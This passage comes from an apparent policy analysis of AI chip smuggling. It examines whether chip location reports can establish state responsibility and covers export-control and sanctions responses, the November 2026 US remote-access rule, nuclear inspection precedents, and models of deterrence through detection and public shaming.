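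For AI chips, the technical questions are which chip replied, whether its signature is valid and how far away the chip can be. Attestation and timing answer these well. The operational questions are how the chips got there, who paid for them and who hid the shipments. The customs data and loan filing in the Megaspeed case begin to answer these. The strategic question is whether a government ordered the purchases, knew of them or had nothing to do with them.

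Beyond the technical level, chip reports provide less evidence of who is responsible than many hacks do. Malicious software may contain comments in its author's language or code from an earlier attack, so investigators can learn something about the people behind it by examining it. A chip's attestation is designed to be the same for every operator. A Chinese army laboratory and a Malaysian hospital with the same model of chip and the same firmware would produce reports that differ only in the chip's identity and the random challenge.

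A rule-setter can be nearly certain about a chip and still have a weak case against a government. Suppose it is 95% sure that the chips are in a country, 80% sure that, if they are, a particular firm brought them there, and 50% sure that, if the firm did, the government ordered it. The chance that the whole accusation is right is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 38%. Better location checks that raised the first figure to 99.9% would raise the total only to 40%, while a witness who raised the last figure to 80% would raise the total to 61%.

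The New York Times reported that Alice Huang had been in contact with China's main spy agency for more than a year. Even if that is true, the contacts alone would not show that the Chinese government directed any of Megaspeed's purchases. The agency may have wanted chips, or it may have wanted to know what the head of NVIDIA was thinking.

### When is a state responsible for what a company did?

The legal rules make the last step even harder. The standard statement of these rules is a set of articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001. A state is responsible under these articles for conduct that counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations.

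An army or ministry is part of the state, so its use of chips is the state's own conduct. A company's conduct generally counts as the state's only if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. State ownership is not enough by itself. Even if Senator Cotton is right about 7Road, and 7Road still owned Megaspeed, an accuser would need evidence that officials directed the purchases.

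The International Court of Justice applies this test strictly. In 1986 it found that the United States had armed, trained and financed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because that would have required proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but the International Court kept its own test in 2007. Under either test, a government that gave a cloud company cheap loans and ignored its imports would be hard to hold responsible for those imports.

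A government can also make someone else's conduct its own by approving and continuing it afterwards. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not treat the initial attack as Iran's act, but it did treat the occupation as Iran's act once Iran's leaders had approved it and decided to continue it. A host government that publicly took over a smuggler's data centre could likewise make the smuggler's conduct its own, but one that merely declined to answer letters probably would not.

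It is easier to argue that a state failed to prevent harm from its territory. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The court reasoned that Albania's control of the territory did not prove knowledge, but that Britain could rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because this control kept it from investigating there. The court also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by later sweeping the mines without consent, partly to collect evidence. A court might rule similarly against a rule-setter that sent agents into a foreign data centre for proof.

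Chip reports could help with this weaker claim, because they can establish what a government knew. Once the United States has given the host a signed reply, a serial number and a likely address, the host can't easily claim it didn't know. It could still say that it made a reasonable effort and found nothing, since duties of this kind usually require diligence rather than success.

However, Albania's duty was to not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violated other states' rights. Smuggling a chip breaks an American export rule, and other countries have no general duty under international law to enforce those rules. The host could know exactly where the chips are, or even run them itself, without committing an internationally wrongful act.

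A treaty could remove this obstacle and also spare the accuser from proving direction or control. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each member internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. If a treaty on AI training had a similar clause for data centres, an accuser would need to show that the forbidden training took place on the host's territory, but not which official ordered it. Location reports would then supply much more of the proof, although the accuser would still need evidence of what the chips had computed.

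## What can other states do when the host blocks any remedy?

A host state that refuses every local remedy still can't stop other countries from restricting what they sell or whom their banks serve. In the opening example, the neighbouring government can keep inspectors away from the thousand chips indefinitely, but it can't force NVIDIA to sell it another thousand. Other states can therefore put pressure on the host or the operator by limiting access to what either wants next.

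Other states can respond in most of the ways open to them without proving that the host government broke international law. Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful act, while countermeasures are lawful only as a response to another state's unlawful act. Refusing to sell chips is normally retorsion, so other states can do it even if the host sheltered smuggled chips without breaking international law.

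### Eight outside responses

| Response, mildest first | Evidence it needs | Who must agree | How the host can blunt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private protest | A credible lead | One government | Promise an inquiry and do nothing |
| Public accusation | Evidence that can survive a denial | One government, preferably with allies | Deny it, or allege spying |
| Listing a firm | Specific facts that give reasonable cause for suspicion | A majority of a US committee | Buy through a new firm |
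| Refusing licences for more chips | A risk of diversion | US agencies | Buy or rent in another country |
| Withholding updates and parts | Knowledge that someone diverted the chips | The manufacturer | Run old software and salvage parts |
| Financial sanctions | In the US, a file that may be secret; in the EU, proof that satisfies a court | The US Treasury, or all 27 EU governments | Use banks that do no business in dollars or euros |
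| Rules for a whole country | A pattern of diversion | The US government | Negotiate or retaliate |
| Suspending reciprocal commitments | A material breach of a treaty | One party or many, depending on the treaty | Call the accusation a pretext |

More severe responses do not always need more evidence. The United States may need less proof about any particular chip to restrict all of Malaysia than to publicly accuse one Malaysian company, because a rule for a whole country can be based on a general pattern.

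A private protest takes little effort and may be enough if the host government has merely ignored a smuggler. But the rule-setter could lose its evidence if the host warns the operator, so any other government that is going to time the chips should do so before the rule-setter sends the protest.

The main American tool against a firm is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters can't supply without a licence. Under the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the firm has acted against American interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. A chip's fast reply from the wrong country would be such a fact, but officials would still have to connect the chip to a firm. The Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy vote on each case, sometimes with the Treasury.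 A majority can add a firm, but removing one takes a unanimous vote unless a department that disagrees with the result appeals to a higher body and ultimately to the President. The need for unanimity makes it hard to offer a firm quick removal in return for cooperation.

A host government that blocks inspectors can get its companies put on US export-control lists. In an October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) made a host government's "sustained lack of cooperation" a ground for listing. *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies* describes the timetable. If a government's inaction has prevented a check for 60 days, BIS generally begins to put the firm on its Unverified List, which is for firms whose honesty it could not confirm. After another 60 days, it moves the firm to the Entity List. In the opening example, the neighbour's refusal could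 therefore put a firm on the Entity List within about four months, even if no chip sent another report.

The first firms BIS listed on this ground were nine Russian ones, according to LexBlog. Around the same time, BIS removed 27 organisations from the Unverified List after managing to check them, so the policy also allows firms to be removed once they are checked. The policy can be unfair to an honest firm whose government turns inspectors away, but it gives that firm a reason to lobby its government, which a letter from an American diplomat would not.

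The easiest way around a listing is to buy through a company that isn't on the list. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can warn exporters that a particular buyer is a front, but it has to find the front first. In September 2025 it tried to close this gap by automatically extending listings to companies at least half owned by listed ones. But a host that can withhold something valuable can bargain for part of a response to be dropped or suspended. The United States suspended the ownership rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on its rare-earth exports. According to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), the suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027.

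The United States can refuse to license chip exports until the buyer satisfies American officials. It can do this alone, even for chips made in Taiwan, because its rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. A host can still look for a seller in a country with looser rules.

A chip report might have its most direct legal effect on repairs and updates. American export law bars companies from servicing an item they know was exported illegally, so a signed reply from a chip in a forbidden country could oblige NVIDIA to stop supporting it. The operator would lose security fixes and performance improvements, but probably not much computing power. At the failure rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, an operator with a thousand chips and no replacements would lose about 18 of them in four years. The operator would also have less reason to keep the chips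 reporting.

Financial sanctions reach further than export controls, because a bank that needs dollars will usually drop a customer that the US Treasury has sanctioned. The Treasury can rely on classified evidence. The European Union needs the agreement of all its member governments to impose sanctions, and its highest court held in the 2013 Kadi case that sanctioning someone requires a "sufficiently solid factual basis". In that court, a signed report that a judge's own expert can check would be more useful than intelligence that nobody may show the judges. The United Nations Security Council needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so it could not sanction China or Russia and probably could not sanction their close partners.

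The United States has no reciprocal commitment to suspend over smuggled chips, because export controls are not an agreement with the host. It could suspend one if the two countries had agreed to limit AI training and the host had broken the limit. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a party to suspend or end a two-party treaty after a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In a treaty with many members, the others must agree unanimously to suspend it for everyone, but a member specially affected by the breach can suspend it between itself and the violator. Ending a treaty is a poor way to restrain either side. When the INF Treaty ended, Russia kept the disputed missile and the United States became free to build similar ones.

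### What the United States did in November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of 16 November, requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and sets conditions for data centres anywhere. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if the necessary reports go to BIS. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs.

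The limits on remote access apply worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That is roughly 760 H100s. If the thousand chips in the opening example were H100s, a single customer using all of them would exceed the threshold. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule does not completely ban renting to Chinese firms.

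Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence "or face future export restrictions". BIS can carry out this threat without entering the building, by restricting the operator's next order. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier remote access are contestable, so operators could dispute them.

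Governments face penalties too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and might restrict their exports to the United States or lower their standing in the American export-control system. BIS would not need to prove that a government directed the smuggling, which the Megaspeed case suggests chip evidence could rarely show. No foreign government had to agree to any of this. Commerce issued the rule, but the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing it.

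Singapore responded by negotiating. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that the government said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws. It also began consulting the affected companies and American officials (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). By 18 November the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026). Singapore was already helping American investigators, so its response is weak evidence of how a hostile government would react.

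On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Exporters need a licence to send these companies any item covered by American export rules, not only chips (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026), and officials will refuse applications by default. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" because, it said, Apex had never diverted restricted chips (Liang, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*, 2026). Even if that is true, it does not fully answer the listing, which was based on the risk of diversion.

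There is no public sign that reports from chips prompted either measure. The Departments of Justice and Commerce say the Megaspeed investigation began in 2024, after monitoring for possible chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. Their account of the later steps does not mention chip reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, reports that corporate records show Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance in June 2024, and customs records show Megaspeed's imports of NVIDIA chips began within a week. A person close to Alibaba called the payment a deposit for rented computing power. Nobody outside the government knows whether Commerce relied on these records when it listed Apex. NVIDIA's compulsory location checks for foreign neoclouds came a week after the listings, according to 박 (2026) in *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인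 의무화*.

Lack of evidence may not have been the main obstacle. About 17 months passed between the visit to Megaspeed and its listing. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused the investigation after NVIDIA's general counsel contacted BIS, and held up the listing for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the department to act. BIS listed the company only after leaks turned the case into a scandal. Prosecutors have since subpoenaed NVIDIA, according to sources quoted in ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026).

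### North Korea, 1992–93

Nuclear inspectors have more experience with hosts that refuse them entry after they find a violation. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept full inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) until 1992. That May, it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990.

IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at the Yongbyon laboratory and dated the plutonium they found. Plutonium from a reactor includes plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so inspectors can date the separation from the amount that has built up since. The samples pointed to several separations between 1989 and 1991, which meant North Korea's declaration was false, but they could not show how much plutonium the country had.

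American satellite images suggested that North Korea had two undeclared nuclear waste sites, and the waste might show how much plutonium it had produced. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions, and China still abstained. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

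The dispute nearly led to war the following year. North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about its past operation, and the United States considered sanctions and an attack on Yongbyon. In October 1994 the two governments instead agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze, which lasted until the agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

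Sampling exposed North Korea's false declaration and forced other governments to deal with it, but this first led to escalation. Restraint came from a bargain that gave North Korea something it wanted. A chip report could similarly start negotiations with a host that won't admit inspectors, if the rule-setter has something to offer. The waste sites also show the limits of partial evidence, since a reply from one chip would leave similar uncertainty about how many others there were.

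### The UN panel on North Korea

After North Korea's second nuclear test, in 2009, the Security Council created a panel of experts to investigate breaches of its sanctions. The panel's eight members had no power to search or arrest anyone. They used satellite images, shipping data and information from governments to identify ships and companies that were helping North Korea. Their reports gave banks, insurers and port authorities names to check.

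By early 2024 the panel was looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons. On 28 March Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members voted to renew it, and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April, although the sanctions stayed in force.

In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, in May 2025, described military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, including the transfer of at least 100 ballistic missiles to Russia in 2024. The UN panel included a Russian and a Chinese expert. The new team has neither, so it can publish findings they would have opposed. But it lacks the UN's authority, and governments that dislike its conclusions can more easily call it partisan.

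North Korea carried out four more nuclear tests while the UN panel existed. The panel's reports made evasion harder, but they neither clearly restrained North Korea nor caused a crisis. They may have been more useful against shipping than similar reports would be against chips, because a ship that carries North Korean coal has to leave North Korean waters repeatedly, while a smuggled chip may never leave the host country. Indonesia detained one such ship, the *Wise Honest*, in 2018, and the United States later seized it.

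The new team shows that governments can pool evidence without the host's consent or a Security Council vote. For chips, governments could agree in advance on how to test reports of violations, and they could share the names of suspect buyers, but they could not make other countries enforce the results.

### Iran, 2025

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had kept undeclared nuclear material at three places as part of a programme that ran until the early 2000s. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at the sites, and Iran had not credibly explained them. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. Iran replied that it would open another enrichment site.

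Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Israel had been preparing its attack for months, so the finding almost certainly did not cause it, but the finding did make the attack easier to justify. The bombing went well beyond what the inspectors had established. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said a few days after the board's vote that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon.

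In early July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. The agency had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, when the attacks began. In November it reported that it had been unable to verify that stock for five months. The bombing damaged the facilities, but it also left other governments knowing less about the uranium that worried them most.

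The UN sanctions on Iran returned through an unusual procedure that Russia and China could not block with a veto, as they could an ordinary sanctions resolution. When the Security Council lifted the sanctions under the 2015 nuclear agreement, it let a party to the agreement complain of serious non-performance. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only block continued relief. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August, and the sanctions returned on 28 September by Greenwich time. Iran, Russia and China rejected the step as legally invalid, so the procedure did not ensure that every government would comply.

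A treaty on AI training could similarly stop chip sales after a formal complaint unless members voted to continue them. This would help when the host has a powerful ally on the deciding body. It would also make a false complaint more dangerous, because the accused country would have to win a vote to avoid the penalty.

In Iran, detection contributed more to escalation than to restraint. Iran did not give up any part of its programme in response to the finding, and the attacks and reimposed sanctions made it less willing to admit inspectors. These three cases are too few to predict what would happen with chips, and the stakes are much lower for a few thousand smuggled chips than for nuclear weapons material.

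### Why leverage shrinks

Of the responses open to other states, refusing to supply more chips best fits chip violations, but it hurts only a host that needs the chips. Rhodium Group's estimates show how much this need depends on Chinese production. The table gives the estimated 2030 ratio of all AI computing power installed in the United States to all that is available to Chinese firms. In the scenario with strict controls, the United States enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access and also stops selling H200 chips to China.

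| Chinese chip production | Looser US controls | Strict US controls |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| Grows quickly | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls more than triple the American advantage if Chinese production grows slowly, but raise it by about two-thirds if production grows quickly. Faster production also weakens the threat of a cutoff, because the host can replace more of what it would lose.

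A government can also lose its leverage by carrying out its threat. The United States can't threaten to stop selling Blackwell chips to China, since it doesn't sell them. Some people in the industry, including Jensen Huang, argue for selling China more chips partly to keep it dependent on American technology. That argument has been tested since January 2026, when the United States began to consider licences for the H200 case by case. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that its own factories were expected to make that year. But Beijing reportedly approved imports selectively, in some cases on condition that the buyer also bought Chinese chips. Tang and Tran conclude that the sales did not seem to be slowing China's effort to replace American technology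 and may have given China more time to do so.

Monitoring could speed up the host's effort to make its own chips, because a government that fears spying has one more reason to pay for them, even if they are worse. Tang and Tran warn that each additional layer of monitoring can shorten the period in which American companies have influence over Chinese AI. As the host switched to its own chips, the rule-setter would have better evidence, but about a shrinking share of the host's computing power.

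The leverage should last longer over countries that don't make advanced AI chips, such as Malaysia and Thailand. There, it depends on whether Chinese companies can make enough chips to export. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to use 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips, but the ministry withdrew the statement a day later. If Chinese chips become plentiful, these governments could respond to an American threat by ordering them.

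The United States can try to delay this by restricting the machines that make chips. According to McGuire, Congress is likely to pass the MATCH Act by the end of 2026. The act would ban the Dutch company ASML from selling China any immersion lithography machines, which print the fine patterns on advanced chips. The ban would work best with the Dutch government's support, so the United States may need an ally's agreement to preserve leverage that it can otherwise use alone.

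## Does the prospect of exposure deter violations?

Exposure deters a violator that expects to lose more from it than the violation is worth. Let *b* be the violator's gain, *p* the chance that the rule-setter detects the violation, *a* the chance that anyone responds after detection, and *s* what the response costs the violator. The expected loss is *p* × *a* × *s*, and a violator that weighs costs against benefits holds back when

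*p* × *a* × *s* > *b*.

Suppose a batch of smuggled chips is worth 100 to its operator, sanctions would cost the operator 400, and better location checks raise the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Chance of a response | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Do the better checks deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 160 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 8 | 32 | No |

The checks quadruple the expected loss in both cases, but that loss exceeds the gain of 100 only when a response is fairly likely. If the chance of a response is 10%, even certain detection produces an expected loss of only 40. With these figures, better detection can deter a violation only if the chance of a response is above 100/400, or 25%.

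Deterrence depends on the product of detection and response, so improving one achieves little while the other is near zero. Sceptics of chip evidence are therefore right wherever the response term, *a* × *s*, is close to zero, for instance when a government has already lost everything that sanctions could take. Where other states are ready to respond but can't find the violations, better detection may be what is missing.

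The chance of detection and the chance of a response can also rise together. A signed reply gives American officials the kind of specific fact they need to put a firm on the Entity List, and it may persuade an ally to join in. If better checks raised the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.8 and the chance of a response from 0.1 to 0.4, the expected loss would rise from 8 to 128.

The chips keep running even after detection, so the operator keeps its gain of 100, whereas a caught thief usually has to return the stolen goods. Only outside responses can therefore deter the operator.

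The real values are unknown. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of chip smuggling is still hidden. If those shares roughly match the chance of escaping detection, *p* is 0.5 or 0.1. With a 0.5 chance of a response, the expected loss is 100 in the first case, which equals the gain, and 20 in the second. This uncertainty helps explain why Feldgoise calls the deterrent effect of location checks unknowable.

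Deterrence also depends on the violator's own estimate of these chances. An operator that has never heard of location checks won't fear them, so the rule-setter has to publicize them, but doing so also tells smugglers what to switch off.

### Inspection games

The model above assumes a fixed chance of detection, but a rule-setter decides how often to check, and an operator tries to predict that decision. Inspection games are mathematical models of this contest. Von Stengel (2014) defines them as games in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is meeting a legal obligation that they have an incentive to break. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace these models to arms-control problems of the 1960s and survey later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

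In a simple version, an inspector decides whether to check and an operator decides whether to cheat, and neither sees the other's choice first. If the inspector always checked, the operator would comply and the checks would look like a waste of money. If the inspector then stopped checking, the operator would cheat, so the only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable.

Suppose a check always finds a violation, *a* × *s* is 200, and cheating is still worth 100. The inspector then checks half the time, which makes cheating and complying equally attractive to the operator. The operator cheats just often enough to make a check worth its cost. If a check costs the inspector 5 and catching a violation is worth 50, the operator cheats 10% of the time.

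In this game, a heavier penalty reduces inspections but not violations. If *a* × *s* doubles to 400, the inspector needs to check only a quarter of the time, which saves money, but the operator still cheats 10% of the time.

The inspector can do better by committing to a rate of checks in advance. If it commits to checking 51% of the time when *a* × *s* is 200, the operator's expected loss is 102, and the operator complies. Von Stengel similarly finds that, in a game with many periods and a limited number of inspections, an inspector who commits to a strategy can induce legal behaviour for as long as inspections remain.

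Automated location checks make it easy to commit to checking, because a server can send a challenge every hour whether or not an official thinks it worthwhile. Committing to a response is harder, because sanctions also harm the country that imposes them. When the time comes, its government may prefer a trade deal, as the United States did when it suspended its rule on subsidiaries of listed firms. The 60-day deadlines for firms whose governments block inspections are one way to commit in advance, if officials keep to them.

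False accusations weaken deterrence too. Avenhaus and colleagues treat inspection as an extension of a statistical test, which can raise a false alarm as well as miss a violation. Let *f* be the chance that the rule-setter wrongly accuses a lawful operator. Obeying the rule then has an expected cost of *f* × *a* × *s*, so the operator complies only when

(*p* − *f*) × *a* × *s* > *b*.

Suppose that a rule-setter detects 70% of violations and wrongly accuses 10% of lawful operators. If *a* × *s* is 200, cheating raises an operator's expected penalty by 120, which is enough to deter it. If the rule-setter then starts to treat every silent chip as smuggled, it catches 80% of violators but accuses 35% of lawful operators. Cheating now raises the expected penalty by only 90, which is no longer enough to deter it, because obeying the rule gives too little protection from punishment.

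*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspector who wants above all to deter violations and, if that fails, to detect them as surely and as early as possible. Early detection of smuggled chips matters even though no one can take them back, because an early report lets a supplier stop the next shipment.

### Reputation, politics and nervous firms

The basic model assumes that exposure hurts only if a government responds. But a company's customers, lenders and insurers may leave it without waiting for sanctions. If this damage to its reputation is *r*, the condition for deterrence becomes

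*p* × (*a* × *s* + *r*) > *b*.

Suppose the chance of a response is only 0.1 and the chance of detection is 0.8. If exposure alone costs the company 100, its expected loss is 0.8 × (40 + 100), or 112, and the threat deters even though governments rarely act. This is the best case for detection without enforcement. It requires a violator with a reputation to protect, such as a cloud company with foreign customers. A shell company set up for a single purchase has no such reputation, and neither its owner nor its customer will mind losing it.

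Domestic politics can make *r* positive or negative for a government. Voters or rivals within the ruling party may blame a leader whose smuggling embarrassed the country, or admire the leader for defying a foreign power. If exposure brings the leader a political benefit worth 60, *r* is −60, and the expected loss of 32 in the table becomes an expected gain of 16. Better detection would then make the violation more attractive.

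A data-centre company that borrows in dollars and wants next year's chips may fear a listing far more than its government does. The rule-setter can then deter the company even if the government remains defiant, and this may be the most realistic way for chip evidence to prevent violations in an uncooperative country. The government can respond by promising to cover the company's losses or by ordering it to go ahead. It is more likely to do either if it wants the computing power for itself than if it has merely ignored a smuggler.

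### What happens to governments after public shaming

The largest body of evidence on whether exposure changes a government's behaviour comes from human rights, where activists often have no other means of pressure. *Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton, 2008) examined 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. It measured shaming by Amnesty International, the magazines *The Economist* and *Newsweek*, and the UN Commission on Human Rights. It compared each country's abuses with the shaming that country had received the year before, allowing for its earlier abuses, wealth, population, wars, treaties and form of government.

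Shaming did not lead to a general improvement. Abuses of political rights, such as unfair elections, tended to decline afterwards, though the decline was statistically clear in only some analyses. Political terror, which includes killing and torture, did not decline, and torture and disappearances became somewhat more common. Each additional source of shaming went with a small rise in torture, of 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 2, so a country shamed by all three sources would score about 0.14 higher than one shamed by none. Terror was still higher five years after the shaming, but after ten years there was no clear difference.

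Democracies did not respond better than other governments, and neither did countries that had ratified the relevant treaties. The results stayed similar when Hafner-Burton accounted for economic sanctions.

Hafner-Burton offers two explanations. Some governments find it easier to pass a law than to control their police or armed groups. Others make a visible concession and offset it with abuses elsewhere. In the 1990s Nigeria's military ruler, Sani Abacha, answered foreign criticism by holding local elections, while his government terrorised citizens to keep them from voting. A host state could similarly return a hundred of a thousand smuggled chips in public and keep running the rest.

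Franklin's *Shame on You* (2008) is more encouraging. It analysed 873 protests and other challenges to governments in seven Latin American countries between 1981 and 1995, and found that governments used less repression after human rights criticism. Its results may differ from those of other studies partly because of the region, and partly because Franklin looked at how governments responded to particular challenges rather than at yearly scores for a whole country. Snyder (2019) describes the overall research as mixed, with effects that depend on circumstances and causes that are hard to disentangle.

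Whether shaming works depends partly on who does it. An essay in Public Seminar argues that the effect depends on the relationship between the two countries, and that shaming often provokes a backlash. In 2014 Senator Ted Cruz proposed naming the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Some people in China responded by suggesting a "Snowden Street" address for the American embassy in Beijing, after the man who leaked American surveillance secrets. With chips, an American accusation against a Chinese company is the kind most likely to make defiance popular. This is a reason to let one of the host's trading partners make the accusation instead, if one has seen the evidence and is willing.

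These studies can't settle whether exposure deters violations, because they follow governments that have already committed abuses. A government that fears exposure may never commit any, so the governments studied are more likely to be those that care little about their reputations. Hafner-Burton's results, if right, show that exposure often fails to stop a violator, but they don't measure how many other governments the prospect of exposure discouraged. Hafner-Burton also acknowledges that causes are hard to establish and that some of the exposed governments might have used even more terror without the publicity.

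### "Deterrence by detection"

Military planners have proposed using exposure to prevent violations. In *Deterrence by Detection*, Mahnken, Sharp and Kim (2020) suggest keeping drones over places such as the Taiwan Strait, the Baltic region and the Black Sea. They argue that China and Russia are less likely to seize territory or harass their neighbours if they know they are always being watched and their actions can be publicised. The drones would be easy to see so that the other side knew about them. The plan needs 92 aircraft, half in the western Pacific and half in Europe, and they would cost about $1.4 billion a year to operate. The United States and its allies would mostly reassign aircraft they already have.

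Mahnken and colleagues work out how many aircraft their proposal would need and what the aircraft would cost, but they do not measure whether surveillance has prevented attacks. Their argument also relies on more than embarrassment, since an attacker should worry that the drones will give enough warning for an "effective response", including forces that arrive in time to stop the attack.

Chip checks lack most of that advantage. A drone may spot troops before they cross a border, but a smuggled chip can't respond to a challenge until someone has installed it and switched it on, so the warning may come in time to stop only the next shipment. Mahnken and colleagues point out that an attack on the drones would itself be evidence of aggressive intent. This part of the proposal carries over well, because an order to disconnect every chip in a country would be similarly suspicious.

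In *Bad Idea*, an essay for the think tank CSIS, Harding (2021) objects that the United States lacks both the technology for such surveillance and a credible will to respond. Harding accepts that deterrence requires detection. But being watched did not stop China from building islands in the South China Sea, and an opponent that expects only criticism can deny the evidence or call it fake. When surveillance misses something, the opponent also learns where the gaps are, much as a smuggler would after moving chips for a year without anyone asking about them.

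*The Fallacy of “Deterrence by Detection”* (Trachtenberg, 2023) gives three examples of exposure that did not deter: a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, Russia's 9M729 missile, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In early 2022 the United States published satellite photographs and an unusual amount of intelligence about Russia's preparations for the invasion, but Russia invaded anyway.

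But in the Ukraine case, the United States had also threatened severe sanctions in response, and Vladimir Putin had said that he expected them. In the model's terms, the chance of detection was close to 1 and the chance of some response was high, but Putin evidently thought Ukraine was worth the likely consequences. The disclosures may still have strengthened the response. Trachtenberg agrees that sharing intelligence helps allies stay united after an attack.

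Trachtenberg leaves out that the Krasnoyarsk case ended differently. American satellites found the radar in 1983, and the Soviet Union at first insisted that it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that it violated the treaty, and his government agreed to dismantle it. The United States had made the radar's removal a condition of further arms agreements, which Mikhail Gorbachev wanted. Exposure did not prevent the Soviet Union from building the radar, but it helped to get the radar removed once Soviet leaders had something to gain from complying.

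Supporters of the idea can also cite examples such as November 2022, when American officials publicized intelligence that Iran might attack Saudi Arabia or Iraq, and no attack came. Exposure may have deterred Iran, or Iran may never have decided to attack. Failures of deterrence are usually obvious, but a success looks the same as if there had never been a plan, so a list of well-known cases will make exposure seem less effective than it is.

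### When publicity encourages others

*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson 2018) argues that exposing a violation can also lead countries that were complying to break the rule, in two ways. Through "pessimism", a government learns that cheating is more common than it thought and expects less disgrace if it cheats too. Through "threat", a government learns that a rival has gained a dangerous advantage and breaks the rule to protect itself.

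The model has a violator, an enforcer that has detected the violation, and another state that has not. The enforcer decides whether to tell the other state. Its best choice depends on whether it can make the violator comply and whether the other state would follow the violator's example.

| | Violator would comply if exposed | Violator would not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Others unlikely to follow | Publicise | Publicise |
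| Others likely to follow | Publicise | Conceal |

Carnegie and Carson compared these predictions with American decisions about 13 secret nuclear programmes active after 1967. The United States concealed what it knew about five of them, in Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, until 1990, Iraq. In all five cases, American officials thought that the government would not give up its programme and that other countries might follow. The United States publicised the other eight.

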